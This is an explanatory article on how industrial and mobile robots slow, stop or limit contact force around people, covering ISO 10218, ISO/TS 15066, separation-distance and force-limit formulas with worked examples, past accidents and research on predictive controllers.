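# Who yields to whom when autonomous robots share workspaces with people

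## What does it mean for a robot to yield to a person?

A robot yields to a person when it slows down, stops, changes its path or waits so that the person can move freely. Engineers build this behaviour into robots that work near people, and safety standards specify how it should work and how reliable it must be. The rules differ by machine because a bolted-down arm, a driverless truck and a two-legged humanoid can hurt people in different ways.

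A robot arm might pack parts into boxes at an unfenced bench while a laser scanner monitors the floor nearby. When a worker comes to collect a tray, the arm slows as she enters the outer part of the scanned area. If she comes closer, it stops with the part still in its gripper. Once she has taken the tray and the scanner detects nobody in the area, the arm resumes where it stopped. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) describes arrangements like this in its technical manual for inspectors. This is called speed and separation monitoring (SSM), which means keeping a robot far enough from a person, for its speed, that it can stop before contact.

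That worker saw the robot yield in two ways, by slowing and by stopping. OSHA mentions a third, in which the robot changes direction to move away from her. In the fourth, called power and force limiting (PFL), the arm keeps moving and may touch her, but its settings cap the force and pressure of the contact so that it does not injure her. This is yielding in a slightly loose sense, since the arm does not clear the way before contact. Installers often combine PFL with SSM. The arm runs fast while nobody is near and, when someone approaches, slows to a speed at which a bump would be acceptable, so it need not stop.

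The standards for shared workspaces also cover hand-guided control, in which a worker steers the arm directly while holding down a switch. The robot does not move on its own in this mode, so the question of yielding hardly arises.

### The part of the machine that yields

A robot yields to a worker through a safety function, which is a function of the control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. The program that packs the boxes usually contains nothing about the worker. In a typical setup, described in the robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, a presence sensor is wired to a dedicated safety input on the robot's controller. A signal at that input triggers a stop, whatever the packing program is commanding at that moment.

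Where a low speed protects people, OSHA also wants a safety function to check that the robot does not exceed it. If a programmer types 1,000 millimetres per second by mistake, a monitor set to 250 stops the arm when it exceeds that limit.

This separation keeps the heavily tested part of the system small. A programmer can correct the packing routine without touching the logic that stops the arm, although a new tool or a heavier part may require new safety settings. But nobody can see those settings by looking at the arm. OSHA suggests that employers check the checksum, a short code computed from all the safety settings, because it quickly shows whether anyone has changed a setting since the last inspection.

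ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of a safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e. For PL d, the second-highest grade, the probability of a dangerous failure must be between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A failure is dangerous if the function would not work when somebody needed it. At the weaker end of that range, a robot running day and night would have one such failure in about 114 years on average, and a fleet of a thousand would have almost nine a year. Most of these failures need not hurt anyone, because a person would also have to be in the way before somebody found the fault. Designers commonly reach PL d with a category 3 structure, in which no single fault may disable the function. This usually means two channels that check each other.

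The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, required performance level (PL) d and category 3 for nearly all safety functions. The 2025 edition instead sets a default for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee. The default is PL d for sensor-triggered stops and for the function that holds the robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The emergency stop has the lower PL c. A designer may depart from a default, but doing so requires a fuller risk assessment and more paperwork.

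The emergency stop may get the lower grade because it is a back-up for when something has already gone wrong. The sensor-triggered stop has to work every time somebody walks in, whether or not that person is thinking about the robot. ABB's manual also treats the emergency stop as a complementary measure that must not replace safeguards.

### How a robot stops

The stop in the packing scene was a protective stop. The safety system triggers this kind of stop to protect a person, and work can resume afterwards. A person triggers an emergency stop by hand, and it overrides every other command. The 2025 edition adds a requirement for a normal stop, for uses such as the end of a shift. IBF Solutions says one reason for this is to discourage workers from using the emergency button as an off switch.

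Those names tell what a stop is for. A separate scheme, the stop categories, tells what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of light robot arms, defines them roughly as follows:

- Category 0 cuts the power at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path.
- Category 1 uses the motors to bring the arm to rest along its path, and then cuts the power.
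- Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on.

A category 2 stop, which keeps the power on, suits the worker who only wants a tray. OSHA notes that keeping the power on allows a quicker return to work and reduces wear on the electrical contacts. Because live motors could move the arm unexpectedly, a safety function monitors the standstill and stops the arm immediately if it moves. On the ABB controller, the inputs for protective and emergency stops can be set only to category 0 or 1.

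### Which document covers which machine

Most of these documents come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. The American ones come from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

| Machine | Document | Main addressee |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot on its own | ISO 10218-1:2025 | Robot maker |
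| Robot with its tool, task and safeguards | ISO 10218-2:2025 | Integrator |
| Driverless industrial truck | ISO 3691-4:2023 | Truck and system maker |
| Industrial mobile robot, United States | ANSI/A3 R15.08, parts 1 to 3 | Maker, integrator, user |
| Industrial robot that balances actively | ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Robot maker |

An integrator is whoever turns a robot into a working installation, which may be a specialist firm or the factory itself. ISO 10218 applies only to industrial environments, which ISO (2025) defines as workplaces that exclude the public and where the people present are working adults, so it doesn't cover robots in shops or homes. ISO 13482 covers service robots, and a replacement for its 2014 edition is in the approval phase.

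Standards for mobile robots are less complete. ANSI divides R15.08 into parts for manufacture, installation and daily use, and A3 (2026) did not publish the part for users until April 2026. ISO's counterpart for industrial mobile robots is still a working draft. It leaves driverless trucks to ISO 3691-4 and balancing robots to ISO 25785-1. ISO 25785-1 was itself still a committee draft in mid-2026. Balancing robots need their own standard partly because a category 0 stop, the simplest safe state for most machines, makes them fall over.

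### What the documents can compel

None of these standards is a law. ISO cannot inspect a factory or fine anyone, and a manufacturer may ignore its standards unless something else makes them binding.

In the European Union, machinery law obliges manufacturers to meet a list of essential health and safety requirements. A standard counts as "harmonised" if the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A machine built to a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, as the testing company Intertek (2026) notes, but a manufacturer who doesn't use it has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

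The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) gave both parts of the new ISO 10218 this status on 7 September 2026. The same decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027, when a new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive. In *New Machinery Regulation*, updated in October 2026, IBF Solutions expected a first list under the new law before the end of the year, and warned that some standards may return with restrictions where they do not cover a requirement that the new law adds.

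In the United States, OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. Its inspectors apply general rules, such as those on machine guarding and locking off power, or the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. An OSHA presentation on robot injuries lists citations under that clause alongside injury cases, including one in which a robot finished its automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail. An industry standard can help show that a hazard was recognised, but the legal basis for the citation is the statute.

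A contract can make a voluntary standard binding between two firms. OSHA advises employers who hire an integrator to write compliance with the US robot standard into the statement of work. Companies also set their own rules. Microsoft, for example, requires every robot system or cell to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Draft standards have the least force. A humanoid maker can follow the draft ISO 25785-1 today, but doing so earns no presumption of conformity.

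### From fences to shared space

The early approach was to keep people and powered robots apart. In January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old Ford employee in Michigan, climbed to the third level of an automated storage area to look into a malfunction. A transfer vehicle in the system that moved the stored parts struck him from behind and crushed him. *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), the Michigan Court of Appeals decision that gives this account, dates the death to 26 January. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* puts it a day earlier and calls him the first human killed by a robot.

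A jury awarded his estate $10 million against Litton, the manufacturer, which later settled for less. The family argued that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. If they were right, nothing in the machine would have responded to a man in its way. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Litton replied that Ford had agreed to keep staff out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. On Litton's account, safety depended on Ford's procedures.

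A fence with an interlock makes a robot yield by cutting its power when someone opens the gate. This works only if people enter through the gate. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over such a fence in 1981 and was crushed by the robot arm he had come to repair. Stopping a robot also doesn't always release a person it has trapped. In 1984, a die-casting operator in Michigan crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor, and colleagues found him pinned between the back of the robot and a steel pole meant to restrict the arm's movement. The robot had stalled but kept pressing against his chest, according to the CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*.

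The United States had a national robot safety standard, R15.06, by 1986. ISO 10218-1 followed in 2006 and ISO 10218-2 in 2011. Meanwhile, safety scanners and force-limited arms were making it practical to use robots without fences, and in 2016 ISO issued a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, on how people and robots could share a space. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved most of that material into part 2. Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and part 2 from 72 to 223 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*).

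Much of the growth comes from spelling out what careful readers of the old text were supposed to infer. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, says the standard now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from "just a few". She led the ISO working group and also works for Universal Robots, so she knows the text well and has a commercial interest in fenceless arms. She explains that a "robot cell" in the new edition is any installation with adequate safeguards, such as a fence, scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

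The United States adopted both parts as R15.06-2025 in August 2025. In October it added a third part for companies that use robots. The Robot Report notes that the ISO texts do not address these companies.

The revision also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO's reason is that collaboration "relates to the application and not to the robot alone", so only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same light arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade, and OSHA warns that even robots with a payload of 3 kilograms can be used in very dangerous applications. An arm that would push a person aside in the open can also trap her against a wall, which is why OSHA wants separate risk assessments even for identical robots in the same plant. A "cobot" comes with useful safety functions, but somebody still has to verify that it will yield properly with the tool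 it carries and in the place where it is installed.

The 2025 text does treat one category of robot as less hazardous in itself. Class I covers very weak robots, whose controls usually need only PL b, and the text prescribes a test of the maximum force that each arm can exert. But that test covers only the bare machine, and the integrator still has to assess whatever the arm is holding.

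## How close may a person come before a robot arm must slow or stop?

Under speed and separation monitoring (SSM), a robot arm must slow down or stop when the measured gap between it and a person falls below the protective separation distance, the smallest gap allowed at that moment. This distance depends mostly on how fast the arm is moving and how long it takes to stop. With the figures worked through below, an arm moving at half a metre per second may continue while a person stands a metre away, but at two metres per second it must start braking when the person is still almost three metres away.

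ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on shared workspaces, gives a formula for this distance, which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce as a sum of six lengths:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person can travel before the robot has stopped. It equals her speed multiplied by the robot's reaction time plus its braking time.
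- Sr is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, before the brakes take effect.
- Ss is the robot's braking distance.
- C is an allowance for reaching in. A hand can pass some way into the monitored area before the sensor detects anything, so the formula adds the length of that reach.
- Zd is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- Zr is the possible error in the robot's own position.

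Gentle braking lengthens the required gap because the robot travels farther before it stops and the person keeps walking toward it for longer.

The formula has a firmer status now than it had in 2016. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions of ISO 10218 clause by clause. The 2011 text listed SSM as one of four methods and gave no details. The 2025 text has a section on SSM and puts the distance formulas in a normative annex, which an integrator must follow to claim conformity. The integrator's handbook must also state the response time of each safety function, which anyone rechecking the distance would need.

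### Where the walking speed comes from

The formula grew out of an older rule for machines that stay in one place. Suppose a press stands behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. The curtain has to be far enough from the press that a person who breaks a beam cannot reach the moving parts before they stop. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate that distance. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 version as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. K is the speed of approach, T is the time the whole system takes to respond, DDS is how far a body part can get past the device before triggering it, and Z covers supplementary distances.

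K, the assumed approach speed, is 2,000 millimetres per second for hands and arms, or 1,600 for walking. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but may not then go below 500. This is presumably because a person has to step forward, not just reach, to cover a longer distance. Leaving DDS and Z aside, a press that stops in 0.3 seconds would need 600 millimetres at hand speed. The walking speed gives 480, so the light curtain goes at 500.

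A robot arm complicates this because the hazard also moves towards the person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, helped to draft the speed and separation monitoring part of ISO/TS 15066. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes how the drafters modified the ISO 13855 equation to include the robot's speed and dimensions. They kept the equation's assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, about 5.8 kilometres per hour.

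The current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), assumes that a person approaches at a brisk walk. It describes its approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". It does not cover running, jumping or falling, and it applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over.

### A worked example

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used an approach speed of 1.6 metres per second for the person and a robot that takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. They set C to 0.25 metres. The two measurement errors are taken here as zero.

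| | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react and brake | 0.55 s | 0.95 s |
| Person's travel (Sh) | 0.88 m | 1.52 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts (Sr) | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |
| Braking distance (Ss) | 0.20 m | 0.80 m |
| Allowance for reaching in (C) | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.48 m | 2.87 m |

The person's travel makes up more than half of the total in both columns. With the arm moving at 1 metre per second, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the arm are both still moving at full speed. These figures assume no measurement error, so a real installation would need a somewhat larger gap.

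A controller often needs the answer the other way round. It has a measured gap, d, and has to work out the highest speed at which the arm could still stop in time. Solving the formula for the robot's speed gives

v = √(vh² + (a·Tr)² + 2a(d − C)) − a·Tr − vh

where vh is the person's speed, a is the braking rate and Tr is the reaction time. With the same parameters, the arm may move at 1.41 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, at 0.56 when she is 1 metre away and at 0.36 when she is 0.8 metres away. At 0.49 metres the permitted speed reaches zero. This is the 0.25 metres for C plus the 0.24 metres that she could walk in the 0.15 seconds before the robot responds.

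### Fixed zones and continuous slowing

Like the packing arm described earlier, many installations rely on a laser scanner that monitors areas of fixed size, here an outer warning field and an inner protective field. These installations never calculate a speed while running. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes cells in which the arm's speed falls in a straight line from full at the edge of the warning field to zero at the edge of the protective field. A more complex curve might allow slightly faster work, but the safety assessor has to understand the rule during acceptance testing, and a straight line is easy to understand.

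A fixed protective field has to be deep enough for the robot's fastest movement. In the worked example, an arm that sometimes reaches 2 metres per second would need a field 2.87 metres deep all the time, even while it is slowly moving a part into a fixture. Some installers also keep the robot's speed constant. As *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* describes, they set it low enough for the most restrictive collision possible at that workplace and accept the longer cycle time.

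Continuous speed scaling recalculates the permitted speed as the gap changes. ISO/TS 15066 allows this, and also lets the system use the measured speeds of the robot and the person instead of fixed values. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 has a separate clause on distances that change from moment to moment, with different calculations for known and unknown directions of approach. Bajrami and colleagues cite earlier work by Scalera and others in which zones that changed size during operation cut total task time by 60.8 per cent compared with a fixed implementation, though that work assumed ideal perception. A scanner with fixed fields only has to detect that something is there, whereas a continuous system also has to measure its position, and sometimes its speed, reliably enough for a safety function.

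### What NIST found when it tested the formula

NIST built a test rig around a robot hanging from an overhead rail. Two laser scanners on opposite sides of the work area tracked anything that moved at leg height, about 0.4 metres above the floor. A computer compared the gap with the distance given by the formula and paused or restarted the robot. Instead of using a person, the engineers pushed a mannequin on a rolling platform towards the robot as it moved back and forth over about two metres. A separate set of infrared cameras recorded the mannequin and the robot.

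The engineers first had to measure how fast the robot could respond. They ran the arm past a light beam at different speeds and noted where it stopped after breaking the beam. The distance the arm covers before reacting grows in proportion to its speed, while the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a curve fitted to the stopping positions separates the two. The robot took 0.113 seconds to react and braked at 5 metres per second squared. When they repeated the test with the laser scanners, detection added 0.251 seconds. They had not tried to speed up the data links, and warned that delays this long would not be acceptable in practice.

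Szabo and colleagues added a safety margin to those times and assumed that a person approaches at 2 metres per second. For an arm moving at only 0.5 metres per second, they calculated a separation distance of 2.15 metres, nearly half of it due to the reaction time. Their printed sum seems to omit the 0.25-metre allowance for the robot's size that their formula includes. Adding it would give 2.40 metres.

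In the first trial, which used the fixed approach speed, the robot stopped in time on all four approaches. In later trials, which used measured speeds, it again stopped in time at 0.5 and 1 metre per second, but at 2 metres per second it was still moving when the gap reached the limit. The limit lay 1.15 metres from the centre of the mannequin, so there was no collision. The engineers thought that errors in the mannequin's measured position might explain the overshoot. One uncertified rig from 2011 is weak evidence about today's products, but it suggests how a sound formula can fail, since the same small error in position or timing uses up more of the margin when everything is moving faster.

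The formula has no term for a person whom the sensors miss completely, since Zd covers only small errors in a detected person's measured position. One person could hide another from the scanners. The tracker also ignored areas where it had recorded fixed objects such as conveyor legs, so if somebody moved an object without updating the record, a person could walk in undetected through the space it had occupied.

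*Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, a later paper by two members of the team, Marvel and Norcross (2016), gives guidance on choosing the inputs, with further analysis and test results. They describe SSM as provided for the robot by an external observing system. An integrator therefore can't get the protective distance from the robot's data sheet, because the sensors and the links between them contribute much of the delay.

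### Why the rule does not ask what the person intends

In its fixed form, the formula uses only the person's position. It assumes she is walking straight at the arm at 1.6 metres per second and will continue until the arm has stopped. The arm's permitted speed is therefore the same whether she is coming for a tray, passing on her way to another machine or standing with her back turned.

The safety function doesn't depend on a model of what people want, so it can't fail because such a model is wrong. It also protects someone who hasn't noticed the robot or who changes her mind halfway. An inspector can check it with a stopping-time measurement and a tape measure, without having to assess how well a predictive model works on new people.

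The assumed speed is still a convention, and people can exceed it. If the arm in the worked example is moving at 1 metre per second and a person runs at it at 3 metres per second from the permitted 1.48 metres, she would reach it after about 0.39 seconds, while it was still moving at roughly 0.4 metres per second. The standard does not account for runners, and doing so would require much larger zones.

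The rule requires more space than necessary when a person is not walking toward the arm. The early version that NIST tested ignored direction, so the robot stayed stopped while a person walked away and restarted only when she was far enough off. The NIST engineers remarked that a stationary robot is very safe and very unproductive. Integrators have similar complaints. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German system integrators in which 75 per cent of respondents said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often.

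### Assuming a slower person, or no person

The easiest way to shrink the zone is to assume a lower human speed in the formula. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (Zhang, Faris and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller in which simulated springs pull a small arm towards its goal and push it away from people's hands. The team checked the controller against the SSM formula in a task where a person placed blocks on a grid around the arm. Because the workspace was small, they assumed the person would approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second, which gave a protective distance of about 0.35 metres.

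With the standard walking speed, the same calculation gives 0.53 metres. It gives 0.63 metres with the 2 metres per second that ISO 13855 uses for hands and arms, which seems the closer match for somebody reaching across a table. The reaction time of 0.08 seconds used in the calculation also looks optimistic, because the camera updated the hand's position only every 0.1 seconds. Even by the 0.35-metre figure, the arm was too close for between 0.5 and 4.6 seconds, on average, in runs lasting a little over a minute. Stronger and longer-range springs reduced that time. The researchers offered the calculation to illustrate tuning and did not present the cell as compliant. Whether contact at such short range would hurt anybody is a separate question, which depends on limits for force and pressure.

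Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed leaving the person's travel, Sh, out of the separation distance when the approaching object is a machine. Automated carts often pass close to robot cells, and an arm whose sensor can't tell a cart from a worker slows down for both. Their method multiplies Sh by 1 for a human and 0 for a machine. They estimated that this would cut the distance from 3.5 metres to 1.5 for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second. They used a thermal camera to tell the two apart, counting anything above 24 °C as human.

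Mistaking a warm motor on a cart for a person would only cause an unnecessary slowdown. Mistaking a walking person for a machine is dangerous, because the formula would then leave out the person's walking distance. This could happen with the wide-angle model, one of the two cameras tested, because it could not detect a person more than 2 metres away and the rule classifies any object with a low reading as a machine. The narrower camera worked out to 4 metres, but several might be needed to cover the same area.

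### Fitting the zone to the traffic

Bajrami and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation in Stuttgart, found a way to use observation while keeping the worst-case assumption. A large protective field lets the arm move fast but causes more stops, because people keep walking into it. With a small field, the arm stops less often but must run more slowly or brake harder. The more productive choice depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is first set up.

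The team mounted a depth camera in working cells at two companies and recorded where people stood and walked over several shifts. Software labelled each person as working at the cell or passing by. It then replayed the recorded movements against each candidate field and counted the stops it would have caused. The recommended field was the one that caused the least total delay from stops and reduced speed. Every candidate had to satisfy the separation formula, assuming a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second.

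In one cell this cut the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. With the braking figures from the worked example, the smaller field would lower the permitted speed from about 1.2 to just under 1 metre per second. Productivity still rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells, but that is a small sample, and confidentiality agreements prevent the team from publishing the full data.

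The camera has no connection to the robot's controls. A safety engineer reviews its recommendation and commissions any new field in the usual way, so camera errors make the advice worse without weakening the protection. The companies required this before allowing an installation. Even so, the team could not recruit a third company. Firms were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed acceptance testing, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In the German survey, 66 per cent of respondents expected safety data to help with risk assessment, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation. Some of the productivity lost to conservative stopping may therefore be due to the burden of reassessing an approved design, and a better formula would not recover it.

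### Replacing the worst case with a prediction

Predicting a person's movement can help much more than choosing a better field. Suppose a person is standing still 1 metre from the arm in the worked example. The classical rule permits 0.56 metres per second, because she might start walking. If the controller assumes that she will stay where she is, the same arithmetic permits about 1.6 metres per second. But an arm at that speed needs 0.79 seconds to stop, and a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.26 metres in that time, which is more than the gap. This calculation overstates the danger, because nobody reaches walking speed instantly. How much it does so depends on how early the system detects that she has begun to move.

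Parma and colleagues measure the person's acceleration as well as her position and speed. Their controller calculates, 500 times a second, how the gap between the robot and the person would change if the robot began an emergency-like stop now and the person's acceleration stayed constant. It then uses the smallest gap predicted during the stop.

The result feeds a control barrier function (CBF), a formula that is non-negative in safe states. Here the function, h, is the smallest predicted gap minus C. If a stop begun now would bring the arm within 0.25 metres of the person, h is negative. A safety filter, which is a separate layer that checks each proposed movement, uses the function to keep the robot in safe states. It does so by limiting how quickly h may fall:

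rate of change of h ≥ −γh

The constant γ determines how late the filter intervenes. At the value of 9.65 per second that the team used in one controller, a margin of half a metre may shrink at up to 4.8 metres per second, a margin of 5 centimetres at only about 0.5 metres per second, and a margin of zero not at all. The robot must therefore slow its approach as it nears the boundary, and it may not cross. At each step the filter searches for the permitted movement closest to the one the robot had planned. Engineers put similar filters around learned controllers.

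The team tested two versions. The first was a plain filter that could push the arm off its path to avoid a person. The second could also slow the arm along its path, and had to keep each joint within a set distance of its planned position. They compared both with the classical formula, using its constant approach speed of 1.6 metres per second. All three ran the same pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds (a little over four hours), against the same recording of human movement.

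| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average time per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical rule | 41 | 100% | 366 s |
| Predictive, kept near its path | 789 | 92.91% | 19 s |
| Predictive, free to leave its path | 994 | 62.91% | 15 s |

The free filter was the fastest, but the arm missed more than a third of its target points, which in a real cell might mean parts left unpicked. The arm also swung into the operator's workspace. ISO 13855 allows a machine to keep its distance by changing its trajectory, but an arm that leaves its path may hit a fixture or confuse the person beside it. The test used a recorded person, so it could not show how someone would react. The constrained version completed about a fifth fewer laps but stayed closer to the planned path, with an average error of 1.4 centimetres, compared with 3.8 for the free filter.

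The nineteenfold gap between 41 laps and 789 probably overstates what prediction adds. ISO/TS 15066 already lets a system use the person's measured speed, and the experiment did not test a controller that used measured speed without also predicting acceleration, so some of the gain may be available under the existing rule. The baseline's lap count also seems too low. The baseline averaged 15 per cent of normal speed, compared with 81 per cent for the constrained controller. If those are averages over time, the baseline should have completed roughly 146 laps, and the paper does not explain the shortfall. The direction of the result is believable, since an arm that brakes for every possible approach in a busy space will hardly move, but the exact ratio is not a reliable guide to other cells.

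The simulations compared the controllers on laps, waypoints and average speed, but not on how often each let the gap become too small. In tests on a real arm, a ceiling-mounted UR10e monitored by a camera and a radar sensor, h sometimes fell below zero when the person moved quickly towards the arm. In some of these cases the arm was already retreating, but in others it was still moving towards the person because its motors could not reverse it fast enough, and it braked before backing away. Parma and colleagues acknowledge that this second state is potentially hazardous.

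They also conclude that their framework mathematically guarantees safety. The guarantee holds only if the person moves as predicted and the robot can carry out the correction the filter requires. If the person lunges suddenly, the prediction fails and the robot may be unable to make the correction. There are smaller gaps too. The software failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004 per cent of its cycles, or about once every eight minutes at 500 cycles a second. Each time, it repeated its previous command for 2 milliseconds. It ran in Python on a desktop processor. A version for factory use would have to be as reliable as the standards require for a safety function, and so would the sensors that estimate the person's acceleration.

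The classical rule is also subject to sensor errors and delays, but a wrong guess about what the person will do next cannot reduce her margin as long as she only walks. Under a predictive controller, a wrong guess can reduce it, most likely when she moves abruptly. Parma and colleagues suggest increasing C to absorb the uncertainty, which would restore some of the distance but reduce the number of laps. To choose the new value, an engineer would need data on how suddenly people start moving near a robot, including the rare cases when somebody trips or lunges to catch a falling part.

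## When may a robot keep moving and touch a person?

Under power and force limiting (PFL), a robot may keep moving and touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below limits set for each part of the body. For example, a moving robot arm may lightly bump the elbow of a worker reaching past it.

*Collaborative Robotics* (2012), by the NIST engineers Falco, Marvel and Norcross, described power and force limiting (PFL) as a function that triggers a protective stop when a contact exceeds a limit. Such a stop would often come too late to reduce the force of the first impact. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), Han, Park and colleagues struck volunteers with a pendulum and found that the force peaked on average 28 to 41 milliseconds after contact, depending on the body part and the shape of the striker. The integrator therefore also has to cap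 the arm's speed before any contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most PFL methods assume contact is always possible. As a result, the arm moves slowly even when everyone is far away.

### Passing blows and clamping

The limits depend on whether the robot pushes a body part that is free to move (transient contact) or clamps it against something such as a tabletop (quasi-static contact). For the back of the hand, the 2016 specification allows 280 newtons during the first half second and 140 after that, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022).

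The limit for clamping is lower partly because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. A free hand also recoils, carrying away some of the energy that a trapped hand would have to absorb. And a stalled robot may keep pressing, as one did on the die-casting operator in Michigan.

For most of the body, the limit for a passing blow is twice the clamping limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that the skull, forehead and face get no such increase, and that the face has the lowest force limit of all, at 65 newtons. Measurements in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) support this caution. The limit proposed there for blows to the forehead is only about 1.4 times the clamping limit. The study's medical advisers ruled out any test on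 the neck muscle because it lies close to nerves that control essential functions.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the person's soft tissue. The highest permitted speed is

v = F / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/mH + 1/mR

- v is the speed of the robot relative to the person just before contact.
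- F is the force limit for that part of the body.
- k is the stiffness of the tissue there.
- mH is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that takes part in the collision.
- mR is the effective mass of the robot at the point of contact.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two and is always smaller than either.

When the robot hits, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, which is when the force peaks. Conservation of momentum implies that the spring has then absorbed ½μv² of energy. A spring under a force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two equal gives the formula. Whether the arm then bounces off makes no difference, because the force has already peaked.

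Suppose the robot's effective mass is 15 kilograms. The specification estimates this as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, so the robot might be an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts carrying a 5-kilogram load. The table uses the 2016 constants as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopted the 2016 contact limits unchanged.

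| | Chest | Hand | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective mass of the body part | 40 kg | 0.6 kg | 4.4 kg |
| Tissue stiffness | 25 N/mm | 75 N/mm | 75 N/mm |
| Force limit, passing blow | 280 N | 280 N | 65 N |
| **Permitted speed, passing blow** | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Force limit, clamped | 140 N | 140 N | 65 N |
| Speed at the clamped limit, same masses | 0.27 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
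| Speed at the clamped limit, body part cannot move | 0.23 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

The robot's arm may hit a free hand at more than twice the speed allowed for a chest, even though the hand is stiffer and has the same force limit. A hand is light and gets knocked aside. If a table holds the hand in place, it can't move aside, and the permitted speed falls by a factor of ten.

The last two rows differ because the specification lowers the force limit for clamping but doesn't change the masses in the model. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped body part should count as infinitely heavy, since it cannot recoil. This makes little difference for the chest, but for the hand the standard calculation allows five times the speed that theirs would. That seems a serious gap, because hands are what people most often put between a gripper and a fixture. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations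 Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) also sets out four ways integrators can read the rules for a fast impact on a body part that cannot move away.

The robot's effective mass is also uncertain, because it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The half-the-mass estimate is usually too high, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be, but in some postures it is low enough to make the calculated speed unsafe. An integrator can get around some of these problems by measuring the impact force. The NIST team built a device that imitates the give of different body regions and records the force when a robot hits it, and the German accident insurers have developed a similar one.

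### Where the limits come from

DGUV, the insurers' umbrella body, contributed much to the numbers. Its *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes how DGUV's institute first searched the literature for injury data and then worked with the University of Mainz to map human pain thresholds.

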